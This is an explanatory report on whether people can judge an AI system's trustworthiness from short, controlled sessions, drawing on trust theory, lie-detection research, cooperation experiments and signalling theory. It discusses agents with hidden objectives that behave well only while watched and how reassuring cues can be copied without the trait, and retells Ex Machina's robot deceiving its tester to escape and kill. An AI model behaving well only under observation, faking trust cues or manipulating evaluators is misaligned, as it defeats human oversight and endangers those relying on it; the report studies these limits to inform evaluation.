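# Can observers judge an AI system's trustworthiness from limited, controlled interactions?

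## What the judge is asked to decide, and on what evidence

In the assessments this report covers, a person judges an AI system's trustworthiness after talking with it, or watching it work, for a limited time and under conditions someone else has set. For example, a tester at an AI company may question a new model for an afternoon, or a volunteer in an experiment may chat with a program for five minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. Either way, the person's verdict also covers behaviour they have not seen. This report calls the person the judge, the system the agent, and the limited interaction a session.

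Such verdicts matter more now that language models do more than answer questions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from single-turn prediction to agents that plan, use software tools and act over long stretches, often with little human oversight at each step. It concludes that competence at a task is no longer enough evidence that people can leave consequential decisions to a system. A judge who has watched an agent do a job well still has to work out how it will behave when nobody is watching.

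### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how far an agent will actually do what the people relying on it need, when it matters. Trust is a person's expectation that the agent will do so, and that expectation may be wrong. A widely used definition from organisational psychology, given in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), adds risk. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. On this definition, someone with nothing to lose is not trusting anybody, which is a reason for caution about experiments where volunteers rate a program's trustworthiness with nothing at stake.

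Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't lead employees to trust him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. The second case applies to AI testing because test sessions also have strong controls. An agent that predictably behaves well while its developers read every output may still be untrustworthy elsewhere.

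Trust does not always match trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Madoff with their savings. She therefore calls "more trust" a stupid aim, and would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. People can also distrust a trustworthy system and refuse to use it.

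Researchers who study how people use AI make the same distinction. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) defines actual trustworthiness as a property of the system and perceived trustworthiness as the user's assessment of that property. The term apparent trustworthiness likewise refers to how trustworthy an agent seems from the evidence of a session. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that users cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues, meaning observable things they may take as signs of it. Experimenters have much the same difficulty. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, finds that the field still lacks concrete measures of actual trustworthiness, and that questionnaires and records of who relied on what do not settle how trustworthy a system actually is. To score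 judges as right or wrong, an experimenter therefore has to know beforehand whether the agent is trustworthy, usually by building it or instructing it to behave in a certain way.

*A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) starts from the international standards definition of trustworthiness, "the ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable manner", and recasts it as an attribute that observers confer when a system's behaviour matches their mental model of how the task should go. For example, observers would consider a robot trustworthy if it pours water smoothly but not if it pours awkwardly. This seems right as a description of how a system comes to appear trustworthy. As a definition of trustworthiness itself, it would make it hard to say that a satisfied observer was mistaken, but the paper's model separately includes whether the system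 really has the characteristics that its behaviour suggests.

Two judges can also reach different verdicts after identical sessions. Mayer and colleagues propose that people differ in a stable propensity to trust, which determines how much they trust a stranger before they know anything about him and affects how they interpret what they learn later.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three characteristics. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which others believe the party wants to do good to them, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is the perception that the party follows principles acceptable to the person relying on it. The last two definitions concern perceptions, but these can be right or wrong about the party itself.

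Each can vary without the others. Their example is a manager who might mentor a junior colleague. A manager with deep knowledge of the company and a spotless record may still have no attachment to her, and may use the mistakes she confesses to benefit the company at her expense. A manager who is fond of her but does not know how the company works may mention the mistakes to the wrong person and unintentionally damage her career.

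A conversation shows ability most directly, but mainly the ability to converse. A judge who asks for a summary of a contract and checks it against the contract has seen how well the system summarizes, but has not seen its other skills. *Relative Importance of Trustworthiness Factors* notes that someone who keeps precise records may not be competent at storing data as the law requires.

Integrity is harder to judge. The evidence Mayer and colleagues list for it is consistent past actions, credible reports from third parties, and a match between words and deeds. In a session, the judge sees much of what the system says but little of what it does, and usually has no access to its past actions or to third parties. Benevolence is harder still. Mayer and colleagues propose that people form a view of integrity early, from observation and hearsay, but gain meaningful evidence of benevolence only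 as a relationship develops. They offer these propositions for testing and present no data of their own. If they are right, a five-minute session is too short to provide meaningful evidence of benevolence.

Judges still rate benevolence, and one reanalysis suggests that their ratings reflect things other than the agent's conduct. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, used data from two experiments in which volunteers searched possibly dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and recommended whether to wear protective gear, advice the volunteer could follow or ignore. The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings, so differences in the volunteers' performance came from their own decisions. Afterwards, the volunteers rated statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" on a seven-point scale.

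In the first experiment, with 199 volunteers, people who had made more correct choices rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, after controlling for the version of the robot and how often they had followed it. Ten percentage points more correct choices went with ratings about 0.3 points higher for benevolence and 0.2 points higher for integrity, though both estimates are only a little over twice their standard errors. Ratings of ability showed no such pattern, but only 78 volunteers had answered all of those items. The experiment did not assign good and bad results at random, so volunteers who understood the robot better may have both chosen better and liked it more. Even if they did, differences between the volunteers changed how benevolent they thought the robot was, while its script stayed the same.

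Bisconti and colleagues report a debate over whether these three characteristics transfer to technology, which may lack will and moral agency, and cite functionality, reliability and helpfulness as substitutes. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) keeps the original three in adapted form, as ability, benevolence of intention, and integrity of process. The adapted form seems good enough for a question about reliance, because a judge can use it without deciding whether a machine has a will. Benevolence then means that the system's goals include the interests of the person it serves, and integrity means that it follows acceptable rules consistently across cases. An agent with a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without disclosing it to the person it is talking to, may have great ability but lack benevolence in this sense.

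### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The best-known test of a machine by conversation, the imitation game, measures whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person, rather than whether the machine is trustworthy. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the original form, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, labelled X and Y, and then says which is which. The answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have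 no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The rules of the imitation game make it a poor test of trustworthiness. Players may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations" of these claims. The machine must also try to mislead the interrogator. A machine that plays well has shown that it can make a judge believe something false. However well current language models play, their results don't show whether anyone should rely on them.

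In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), written and directed by Alex Garland, the judge must decide whether a robot is conscious rather than whether it can imitate a human. Caleb, a programmer, wins a week at the isolated home of Nathan, who runs the company he works for. Nathan has built a humanoid robot called Ava and wants Caleb to test her in a series of conversations. Ava is locked in an apartment under surveillance. She causes power cuts so that the two can talk unobserved, warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar, and shows a romantic interest that Caleb begins to return. When Caleb learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory after the test, he alters the security system so that the doors will open in the next power cut. Nathan then tells him that Ava has only pretended to care, that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile, and that the true test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape.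 Ava kills Nathan and escapes, leaving Caleb locked in the building.

The film *Ex Machina* is not evidence about real machines, but it separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a machine is conscious and whether it can be trusted. Caleb, unlike Turing's interrogator, knows that he is dealing with a machine. *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon* describes his question as whether the machine is simulating consciousness or has it. But he goes on to open the doors for Ava, and whether he should depends on how she will behave once she is out, about which he has gathered almost no evidence. Establishing that she is conscious would not settle this, since plenty of conscious beings break their word. Throughout, Caleb is also an instrument in another man's experiment.

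In *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review of the film for psychologists, Roess (2016) also criticizes the experiment. He argues that Ava can pass only by deceit and manipulation, so any machine that passes will be amoral and calculating. Roess finds the ending less convincing. He cites simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, although both do better by cooperating. Reciprocity with some forgiveness generally wins in these simulations, and he infers that a really capable AI would not abandon its only ally. But that result depends on further rounds, and Ava has none to play with Caleb once the doors are open. Caleb's experience of her is therefore least useful for predicting whether she will abandon him, and his life depends on that decision.

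Whether people can rely on an AI system is a separate question from whether it passes for human or has a mind. Philosophers also distinguish relying on something from trusting someone, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens its account of what trust is with this contrast. A judge can decide whether to hand a task to a machine without settling whether the machine is a fit object of the fuller, interpersonal kind of trust. The judge's verdict is a forecast that the system's later conduct will prove right or wrong, whereas the interrogator in Turing's test is asked about something that is already a fact when the questioning begins.

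### From disposition to prediction

The forecast depends on a chain of inference. An agent has a disposition, a standing tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. The disposition shapes its behaviour in the session. The judge notices some of that behaviour as cues, forms a verdict from them, and uses the verdict to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Every link can fail:

1. From disposition to behaviour in the session: an agent with a bad disposition may behave well because the session gives it no occasion, or no reason, to behave badly.
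2. From behaviour to cues: the judge may overlook the one telling detail, or the channel may not carry it.
3. From cues to verdict: the judge may notice a detail and misread it, for instance by taking fluency for honesty.
4. From verdict to prediction: the judge may be right about the agent in the session and wrong about how it acts with other users, tools or temptations.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) models much of this chain, drawing on psychological work on how people assess one another. In the model, accuracy depends on four conditions, which *Trust in AI* (2024) explains: a cue must be relevant to the trait, as figures on a system's accuracy are relevant to its ability; it must be available to the judge; the judge must detect it; and the judge must interpret it correctly. The first two conditions depend on the system and the last two on the judge. A more perceptive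 judge is therefore only a partial remedy, because skill cannot help if the session contains no relevant cue.

If the relations along the chain are linear and the errors at each link are independent, the correlations multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of four pairs correlates at 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one: disposition and session behaviour, session behaviour and cues, cues and verdict, and disposition and behaviour elsewhere. The verdict then correlates with behaviour elsewhere at $0.7^4$, or about 0.24, and accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in it. An agent that adapts to its judge would break the assumption of independent errors.

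The strength of the links depends a good deal on how the organisers limit the session. A short session can miss rare misconduct. If an agent misbehaves in one conversation out of 200, independently each time, a judge who holds ten conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A judge limited to typed text cannot see what the agent does outside it. Conduct on subjects that never come up also stays unknown, although Turing let his interrogator raise almost any field of human endeavour. In a laboratory, the stakes are often trivial for the judge, and the agent may have little to gain by misconduct. If a model has no access to money or email, the judge cannot observe what it would do with them. Finally, whoever chose the setting may want a particular answer. Nathan picked the rooms, the cameras and the judge, and a company demonstrating its own product has some of the same control.

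### Two ways to be wrong

Misplaced trust is reliance on an agent that will let people down, and misplaced distrust is refusal to rely on one that would have served them well. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, call these errors overtrust and undertrust. Their example of overtrust is automation bias (the habit of deferring too readily to a machine), and their example of undertrust is disuse.

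If a judge trusts an agent wrongly, the agent can damage anything it has power over, and the harm can spread well past the judge. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor*, a lecture on financial and other audit, describes misplaced trust "on a colossal scale" that harmed millions of lives, businesses and families. It adds that ill-placed trust can be quite valuable to those in the business of duping others, so some people work to bring this error about. If the judge distrusts an agent wrongly, people lose the benefit it would have provided and suffer any harm done by whatever they use instead. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody records the help that an unused system would have given.

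No judge can be certain of avoiding both errors. According to a lecture hosted by the University of Cambridge, people need trust only where they lack guarantees or proofs, and some trust will inevitably be misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes justified trust, which keeps the danger of trusting small, from well-grounded trust, which removes it. A judge working from a session can hope for justified trust, but may reason well and still be wrong.

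How much evidence the judge needs depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent will do what people need, $B$ the benefit if it does and $L$ the loss if it does not, both relative to not using the agent. Relying on the agent is better when $pB > (1-p)L$, or equivalently $p > L/(B+L)$. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the judge needs to be more than 90 per cent sure; if it would be 99 times the benefit, more than 99 per cent. A session that raises the judge's confidence from 80 to 95 per cent should therefore change the decision in the first case but not the second. If a verdict of "trustworthy" does not specify the task and the stakes, people cannot tell which case they are in.

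## How well people judge honesty and cooperation in short encounters with other people

How much weight a judge's verdict deserves depends on how often such verdicts are right. Psychologists have measured how accurately people judge each other since the 1940s, mostly by asking volunteers to distinguish lies from truths. In a smaller group of experiments, volunteers predict whether a stranger will cooperate in a game played for money.

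### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges, usually college students, watched recordings of 16 strangers, each making one statement that lasted a little under a minute. Usually, half of the statements were lies told at the experimenter's request. The judges classified each statement as true or a lie on the spot, without training, lie detectors or any chance to check the facts.

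In the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judging whether others were lying were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. The best-scoring group of judges reached 73 per cent, but Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most plausible explanation for occasional high scores, because scores varied a lot among experiments with few judgements and very little among those with many. When police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts judged the same statements as ordinary people, they were no better at telling lies from truths.

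The judges did better on truths (61 per cent correct) than on lies (47 per cent) because of truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than dishonest. They called about 56 per cent of statements honest. Someone with no skill who did the same would get 56 per cent of truths and 44 per cent of lies right, which is not far from the judges' results. Bond and DePaulo suggest that truth bias arises partly because people accept most statements at face value and are reluctant to imply that someone is a liar, and partly because speakers try to appear honest and often succeed. They add that the experiments may understate truth bias in daily life, where people don't have to decide whether each thing they hear is true.

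More suspicious judges would not do much better. In experiments where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths. Bond and DePaulo calculate that judges who were no better at telling lies from truths, but equally accurate on both, would still be right only about 55 per cent of the time. The main problem is therefore that lies and truths look much alike to judges.

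### What a verdict adds to the base rate

Because judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of lies among the statements they judge. If that share is $b$, the expected accuracy is

$$0.61(1-b) + 0.47b.$$

Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy would be roughly 60 per cent where almost nobody lies and 48 per cent where almost everybody does, assuming that judges do not become more suspicious where lying is common. These figures can mislead, because where 5 per cent of statements are lies, their formula gives 60 per cent, but someone who called every statement honest would score 95 per cent without catching any lies.

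A more useful question is how much a verdict should change one's estimate that a statement is a lie. Suppose that 5 per cent of statements are lies and that judges perform as they did in the experiments. They then call 53 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths honest. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a statement is a lie after a verdict of "honest":

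$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{"honest"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.53}{0.05 \times 0.53 + 0.95 \times 0.61} = \frac{0.0265}{0.606} \approx 4.4\%.$$

After a verdict of "deceptive", the chance is

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{"deceptive"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.47}{0.05 \times 0.47 + 0.95 \times 0.39} = \frac{0.0235}{0.394} \approx 6.0\%.$$

Here is the same calculation for 10,000 statements:

| | Judged honest | Judged deceptive | Total |
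|---|---|---|---|
| Truths | 5,795 | 3,705 | 9,500 |
| Lies | 265 | 235 | 500 |
| All statements | 6,060 | 3,940 | 10,000 |

A verdict of "deceptive" raises the estimated chance that a statement is a lie from 5 per cent to 6.0 per cent, and a verdict of "truthful" lowers it to 4.4 per cent. About 94 out of every 100 accusations are false. The verdicts have so little effect because judges call 47 per cent of lies deceptive, but also 39 per cent of truths, so a verdict of "deceptive" multiplies the odds of a lie by only about 1.2. Sixteen judges, with errors independent of one another, would all have to call a statement deceptive before it was more likely than not to be a lie. Judges who watch the same session tend to see the same misleading details, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

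A higher base rate does not make the verdicts much more useful. If someone is already 80 per cent sure that a statement is true, a verdict of "honest" raises this to about 82 per cent. That is still below the 90 per cent needed to justify relying on the statement when the loss from misplaced reliance would be nine times the benefit.

These figures are for judging single statements rather than lasting dispositions. A student who lies briefly because an experimenter asked her to may be trustworthy, and a swindler says many true things every day. An agent with a hidden objective could go through a whole session without saying anything false. The calculation therefore shows how little a weak test can change an estimate, but people could be better or worse at spotting an untrustworthy agent than its rates suggest.

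Bond and DePaulo also point out that the experiments remove much of the evidence people normally use. People asked how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They described physical evidence or information from third parties, which often took days, weeks or months to emerge. By making everyone lie, the experiments also remove any signs that distinguish habitual liars from people who hate lying. The 54 per cent therefore measures how well judges do with only a short performance to go on, and a judge in a single controlled session is in roughly the same position.

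### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges could be doing badly because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few useful cues to find. Training would help in the first case but not much in the second. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the two explanations using the lens model, psychologist Egon Brunswik's 1950s account of how people judge things they cannot observe directly.

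In the lens model, a judge infers a fact from a set of cues. Each cue has a validity, its correlation with the fact, and a utilization, its correlation with the judge's verdicts. For example, the amount of detail in a statement correlates at −0.20 with lying and at −0.37 with judgements of lying. Liars give somewhat fewer details, and judges correctly treat a lack of detail as suspicious but give it too much weight.

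For several cues together, the model uses two statistical predictions. One predicts the fact from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's verdict from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the facts.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the facts and the best prediction of them from the cues. It is low if the cues carry little information, whoever the judge is.
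- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the best prediction of them from the cues. It is low if the judge uses the cues inconsistently, or relies on something else.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the way that the facts warrant.
- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two predictions. It is above zero if the judge picks up something real that the measured cues leave out.
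- The two square roots show how much the cues leave unexplained in the facts and in the verdicts, and so how much room there is for $C$ to matter.

Hartwig and Bond estimated $R_e$ at 0.36 from 59 groups of speakers and $R_s$ at 0.63 from 30 groups. They took $r$ as 0.21 from Bond and DePaulo's review and assumed that $C$ was zero, which removes the second half of the equation. This let them solve for $G$:

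$$0.21 = 0.93 \times 0.36 \times 0.63.$$

On these figures, judges already weight the cues about as well as they could. If $G$ rose to 1, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also became perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.36, the maximum possible with the information in the cues. Doubling that information without changing the judges would raise accuracy to 0.42. Hartwig and Bond therefore conclude that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for instance by changing how interviewers question them, would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

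Their $G$ of 0.93 is less certain than it looks. Nobody had reported $C$ for judgements of deception, so they also tried values typical of other kinds of judgement, 0.02 to 0.06, which gave a $G$ between 0.73 and 0.86. The $r$ of 0.21 is another difficulty, because Bond and DePaulo derived it by comparing judges' average performance with the spread between judges. For a single verdict on a single statement, success rates of 61 and 47 per cent amount to a correlation of only about 0.09. A lower $r$ would imply a lower $G$, unless $R_s$ for single verdicts is lower too. The 0.93 is probably best read as a sign that judges use cues fairly well, not as a precise measurement.

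Other evidence in the same paper does not depend on that number. Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to lying also tended to be more strongly related to judges' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.59. Within 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both relations, the correlation averaged 0.72. The cues were weak, with correlations that averaged, ignoring the sign, about 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with verdicts. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably read in the wrong direction.

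People also seem not to know which cues they use. In surveys around the world, they most often say that liars avoid eye contact. But eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judged deception, weaker than most other cues. Judges relied most on whether a speaker seemed competent, which had a correlation of −0.59 with judged deception. Apparent competence may be almost useless for detecting lies. Its correlation with actual lying was −0.02, though this comes from only three studies with 90 speakers in total.

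Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, objects that lens-model studies treat cues as independent, when people respond to someone's whole demeanour. This seems a fair criticism of comparisons of one cue at a time. It applies less to $R_e$ and $R_s$, which come from analyses that combine several cues, although these analyses can include only the cues that researchers thought to measure.

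Levine's evidence supports Hartwig and Bond's view that cues to lying are weak. He found that the apparent effect of many cues shrank as studies accumulated. In a 1981 review, liars' voices were higher than truth-tellers' by 2.26 standard deviations, a difference large enough to make vocal pitch an excellent lie detector. By 2003, the difference across 21 studies had fallen to 0.21. Across 32 studies of eye contact, liars and truth-tellers differed by 0.01 standard deviations.

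People can judge quite well when the cues are informative. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 lens-model studies on subjects other than deception, in which accuracy averaged 0.56 and $R_e$ averaged 0.80. In deception studies, judges have little to distinguish liars from truth-tellers, because both want to be believed and work at it.

### Predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

Lie-detection experiments test whether people can tell if a statement is a lie, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent wants to know what it will do. Several experiments come closer to testing this by letting strangers talk before they play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game in which they can cooperate or betray each other.

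An experiment at Northeastern University found some evidence that people can predict how cooperative a stranger will be after a short conversation. Forty-three pairs of students who did not know each other talked for five minutes, either face to face or by text chat without emoticons. Each student then received four tokens, worth one dollar each if kept and two dollars each to the partner if given away. The students decided how many to give and predicted how many their partner would give. The researchers estimated that predictions were about 37 per cent more accurate after face-to-face conversations. Students gave about the same amount in both conditions, so greater generosity does not explain the difference.

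The statistical evidence for this was borderline (p = .05). If the channel made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur about one time in twenty. The design also excluded strategic deception. The students did not know what game they would play and were not allowed to discuss what was coming, so they could not make false promises about it. The result therefore applies to reading people who have no particular reason to hide their intentions, which is much easier than reading an agent that is trying to pass a test.

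The researchers then searched the recordings for the cues responsible. They coded 12 kinds of behaviour and settled on four: touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away. None predicted selfishness by itself, but students who showed more of the four together gave fewer tokens. The researchers chose these four using the same data that showed the relation, so it could have been an accident of that sample. In a follow-up experiment, a robot made the same gestures. That experiment tested whether the cues change what people believe, so it couldn't show that they reveal what a person will do.

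*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) tested the four gestures on a new group of 105 students. The students talked for ten minutes in groups of three, then played an unannounced prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two people in their group. Each player could keep three dollars or transfer it, which gave the other player six. The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their decisions. They earned a dollar for each correct guess about the others' choices, but their guesses were no better than chance. The gestures did not predict who would defect or whom the students suspected of defecting.

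People who watched the conversations on video did slightly better, but only when they had not been told about the game beforehand and were judging the opposite sex. Because this result appeared in only one part of the data, it is weak evidence that onlookers can spot defectors. The experiment had no text-chat condition, so it does not directly contradict the finding that people predict better face to face. But it casts doubt on the four cues and suggests that any general skill at reading strangers is small or unreliable.

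Whether judges did "better than chance" in these experiments depends on the benchmark. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) criticize the one that Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) and Brosig (2002) used. If 70 per cent of players cooperate and judges guess "cooperate" at random 70 per cent of the time, they will be right in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 58 per cent, of cases. The earlier experiments counted anything above that figure as success, but someone who guessed "cooperate" every time would be right in 70 per cent of cases. Belot and colleagues say that the judges in those experiments did no better than chance by this stricter standard. Judges who beat the lower benchmark have picked up some information, but they must beat the higher one to show that their guesses are more accurate than the base rate alone. Manson and colleagues'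 conversation partners could not beat even the lower benchmark.

Belot and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities. They used 69 episodes of a Dutch television show in which two finalists each chose whether to share or grab a sum of money (median 1,683 euros). If both shared, they split it; if only one grabbed, that player took everything; and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The players chose freely and in public, so they had real reasons both to grab and to appear honest. Overall, 43 per cent of players shared. The researchers paid 169 observers for accuracy in estimating each player's chance of sharing, both before and after the players spoke to each other.

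On average, observers rated players who went on to share as 7 percentage points more likely to share than players who went on to grab. This is modest skill, and some of it came from cues other than sincerity. Women shared more often than men, and observers expected this, though they underestimated the difference. Observers also raised their estimates when a player volunteered a promise to share, and these players were in fact more likely to share. But observers could not tell which of these promises were false.

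Observers did better when the presenter unexpectedly asked players what they intended to do. Players always answered that they would share, so the answer itself did not help predict their choice. Yet observers became more confident after answers that turned out to be true, but not after answers that turned out to be false. Belot and colleagues call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who catches suspects off guard with one last question. It suggests that how a question arises can affect how much the answer reveals, at least when the person answering feels the pressure of being caught out.

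Observers who started with low estimates tended to raise them, and those who started with high estimates tended to lower them. This is inconsistent with Bayes's rule, which implies that before hearing any evidence, an observer should expect her later estimate to equal her present one on average. The observers' final estimates therefore reflected a drift towards the middle as well as whatever they had learned from the players.

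### What carries over to an agent met only through text

A judge who meets an agent through typed text cannot see gestures or hear a voice, but this may not make lies much harder to detect. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who read transcripts distinguished lies from truths about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker, and better than people who watched video without sound. Much of the useful information was apparently in the words.

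In the Northeastern study, by contrast, text chat made people worse at predicting generosity. The two findings are compatible because a reader can check a statement for detail and plausibility, but small talk about life in Boston gives little evidence of how someone will divide money. A judge may therefore need cues from the face and body. Predicting what an agent will do is more like predicting generosity than checking a statement, so a text session may leave out the only cues that helped.

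Even the verbal cues to lying may not transfer from people to AI systems. Hartwig and Bond suggest that people's lies tend to be vague because liars may not know the subject well, may be less committed to what they say, or may fear that someone will disprove it. A language model can produce a detailed and orderly account whether or not it is true, so detail could be a much less valid cue to its honesty. Apparent competence is a greater worry because it had the strongest influence on judges' verdicts about people, and a fluent model appears competent in almost every answer.

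Promises present a similar problem. A judge can read a promise in text as easily as hear it, and in the game show a voluntary promise was informative. Belot and colleagues attribute this to the psychological discomfort of breaking one's word. There is no reason to assume that an AI system feels the same discomfort, and a developer can train a system to make reassuring promises to everyone.

Truth bias could partly carry over to AI systems, but the evidence from people is mixed for text chat. Judges who talked with the speaker called about 65 per cent of statements honest, compared with about 56 per cent for judges who watched the speaker talk to somebody else. Experiments that compared the two directly also found that judges who talked with the speaker were more trusting, with no significant difference in accuracy. But people who read transcripts were less inclined to believe the speaker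 than people who saw and heard the same statements. A judge who chats with a system by text is both talking with the speaker and reading the statements, so these results do not settle whether she will be more or less trusting than usual.

The base-rate calculation and the lens equation apply to any agent, but their inputs have to come from the agents being judged. For an AI system, $R_e$ might be lower than for people, because training can remove the awkwardness that sometimes gives a human liar away. It might also be higher, because a model may have telltale habits that no human liar shares.

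## How signs of trustworthiness can be produced without the trait

Detail is a slightly useful cue to honesty in people because liars have some trouble inventing it. A cue stays informative only while untrustworthy agents have difficulty producing it or must give something up to do so. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that nobody can read a stranger's cooperativeness both easily and with certainty, because otherwise nobody would have dealt with opportunists and they would have died out.

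### When a cue stops being informative

Signalling theory, which studies how people infer hidden qualities from what others choose to show, compares how much different senders lose by sending the same signal. Suppose a money-back guarantee earns a kettle maker an extra £5 per kettle, and each refund costs £40. A maker whose kettles fail 1% of the time expects to pay 40p per kettle in refunds, while one whose kettles fail 30% of the time expects to pay £12. Only the maker of good kettles gains by offering the guarantee, so buyers can treat it as evidence of quality.

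In general, let $b$ be the benefit of being trusted, $c_T$ the cost of the signal to a trustworthy sender and $c_U$ its cost to an untrustworthy one. The signal separates the two types if

$$c_T < b < c_U.$$

If the signal costs both types less than $b$, both will send it. For example, a swindler can adopt a friendly tone about as easily as an honest adviser can, and a language model can produce a warm sentence as easily as a cold one.

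The effect on a judge is easy to calculate. Imagine 100 agents, of which 80 are trustworthy, and suppose that 72 of those 80 show some reassuring cue. How much the cue should raise a judge's confidence depends on how many of the 20 untrustworthy agents show it too:

| | Trustworthy agents showing the cue | Untrustworthy agents showing the cue | Chance that an agent showing the cue is trustworthy |
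|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is hard to copy | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 72/74, or 97% |
| Some agents copy it | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72/84, or 86% |
| Both types show it equally often | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 72/90, or 80% |

In the last case, the judge was 80 per cent sure that the agent was trustworthy before she looked for the cue, and she should stay 80 per cent sure whether or not she sees it, since eight of the ten agents without it are also trustworthy.

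A judge who does not know that untrustworthy agents have learned to copy the cue will keep treating it as hard to copy. She will be 97 per cent sure that an agent is trustworthy when she should be 80 per cent sure. If the stakes require her to be 90 per cent sure, she will rely on an agent she should have turned down.

### A robot with borrowed gestures

An experiment with a humanoid robot called Nexi showed that a cue can change people's trust even when it carries no information about the agent. Researchers at Northeastern University ran it as a follow-up to their work linking four gestures to selfishness in students. Sixty-four people from the Boston area each talked for ten minutes with Nexi, which was built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two experimenters secretly operated the robot from another room. One spoke its scripted answers while software copied her head movements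 to Nexi's head, and the other controlled its arms and torso.

Nexi made each of the four gestures, such as crossing its arms, one to three times with 31 of the volunteers. With the other 33, it made different conversational gestures but moved roughly as much overall. The woman who spoke for it did not know which gestures each volunteer was seeing. The volunteers then rated the robot and played the token game from the first experiment, believing Nexi was their partner.

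Volunteers who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about 0.7 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, but did not like it any less. Volunteers who distrusted Nexi more also expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer, by a little under 0.2 tokens for each point of distrust. Multiplying the two figures gives a difference of only about 0.14 tokens out of a possible four. The researchers found no further effect of the gestures on the game. They assigned only the gestures at random, so people who were wary of robots in general may have both distrusted Nexi more and given it less.

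The effect on trust is better established, but it could not have reflected anything about Nexi's character, because the researchers assigned the gestures at random and the robot had no inclination to share or keep tokens. The gestures may not reveal much about people either, since they failed to predict defection when Manson and colleagues tested them on new students. Nexi lost trust by making the gestures, so a designer could make a robot more trusted by leaving them out, without making it more dependable. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* draws the uncomfortable implication that learning more about how trust works also teaches people how to deceive.

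### What raters reward

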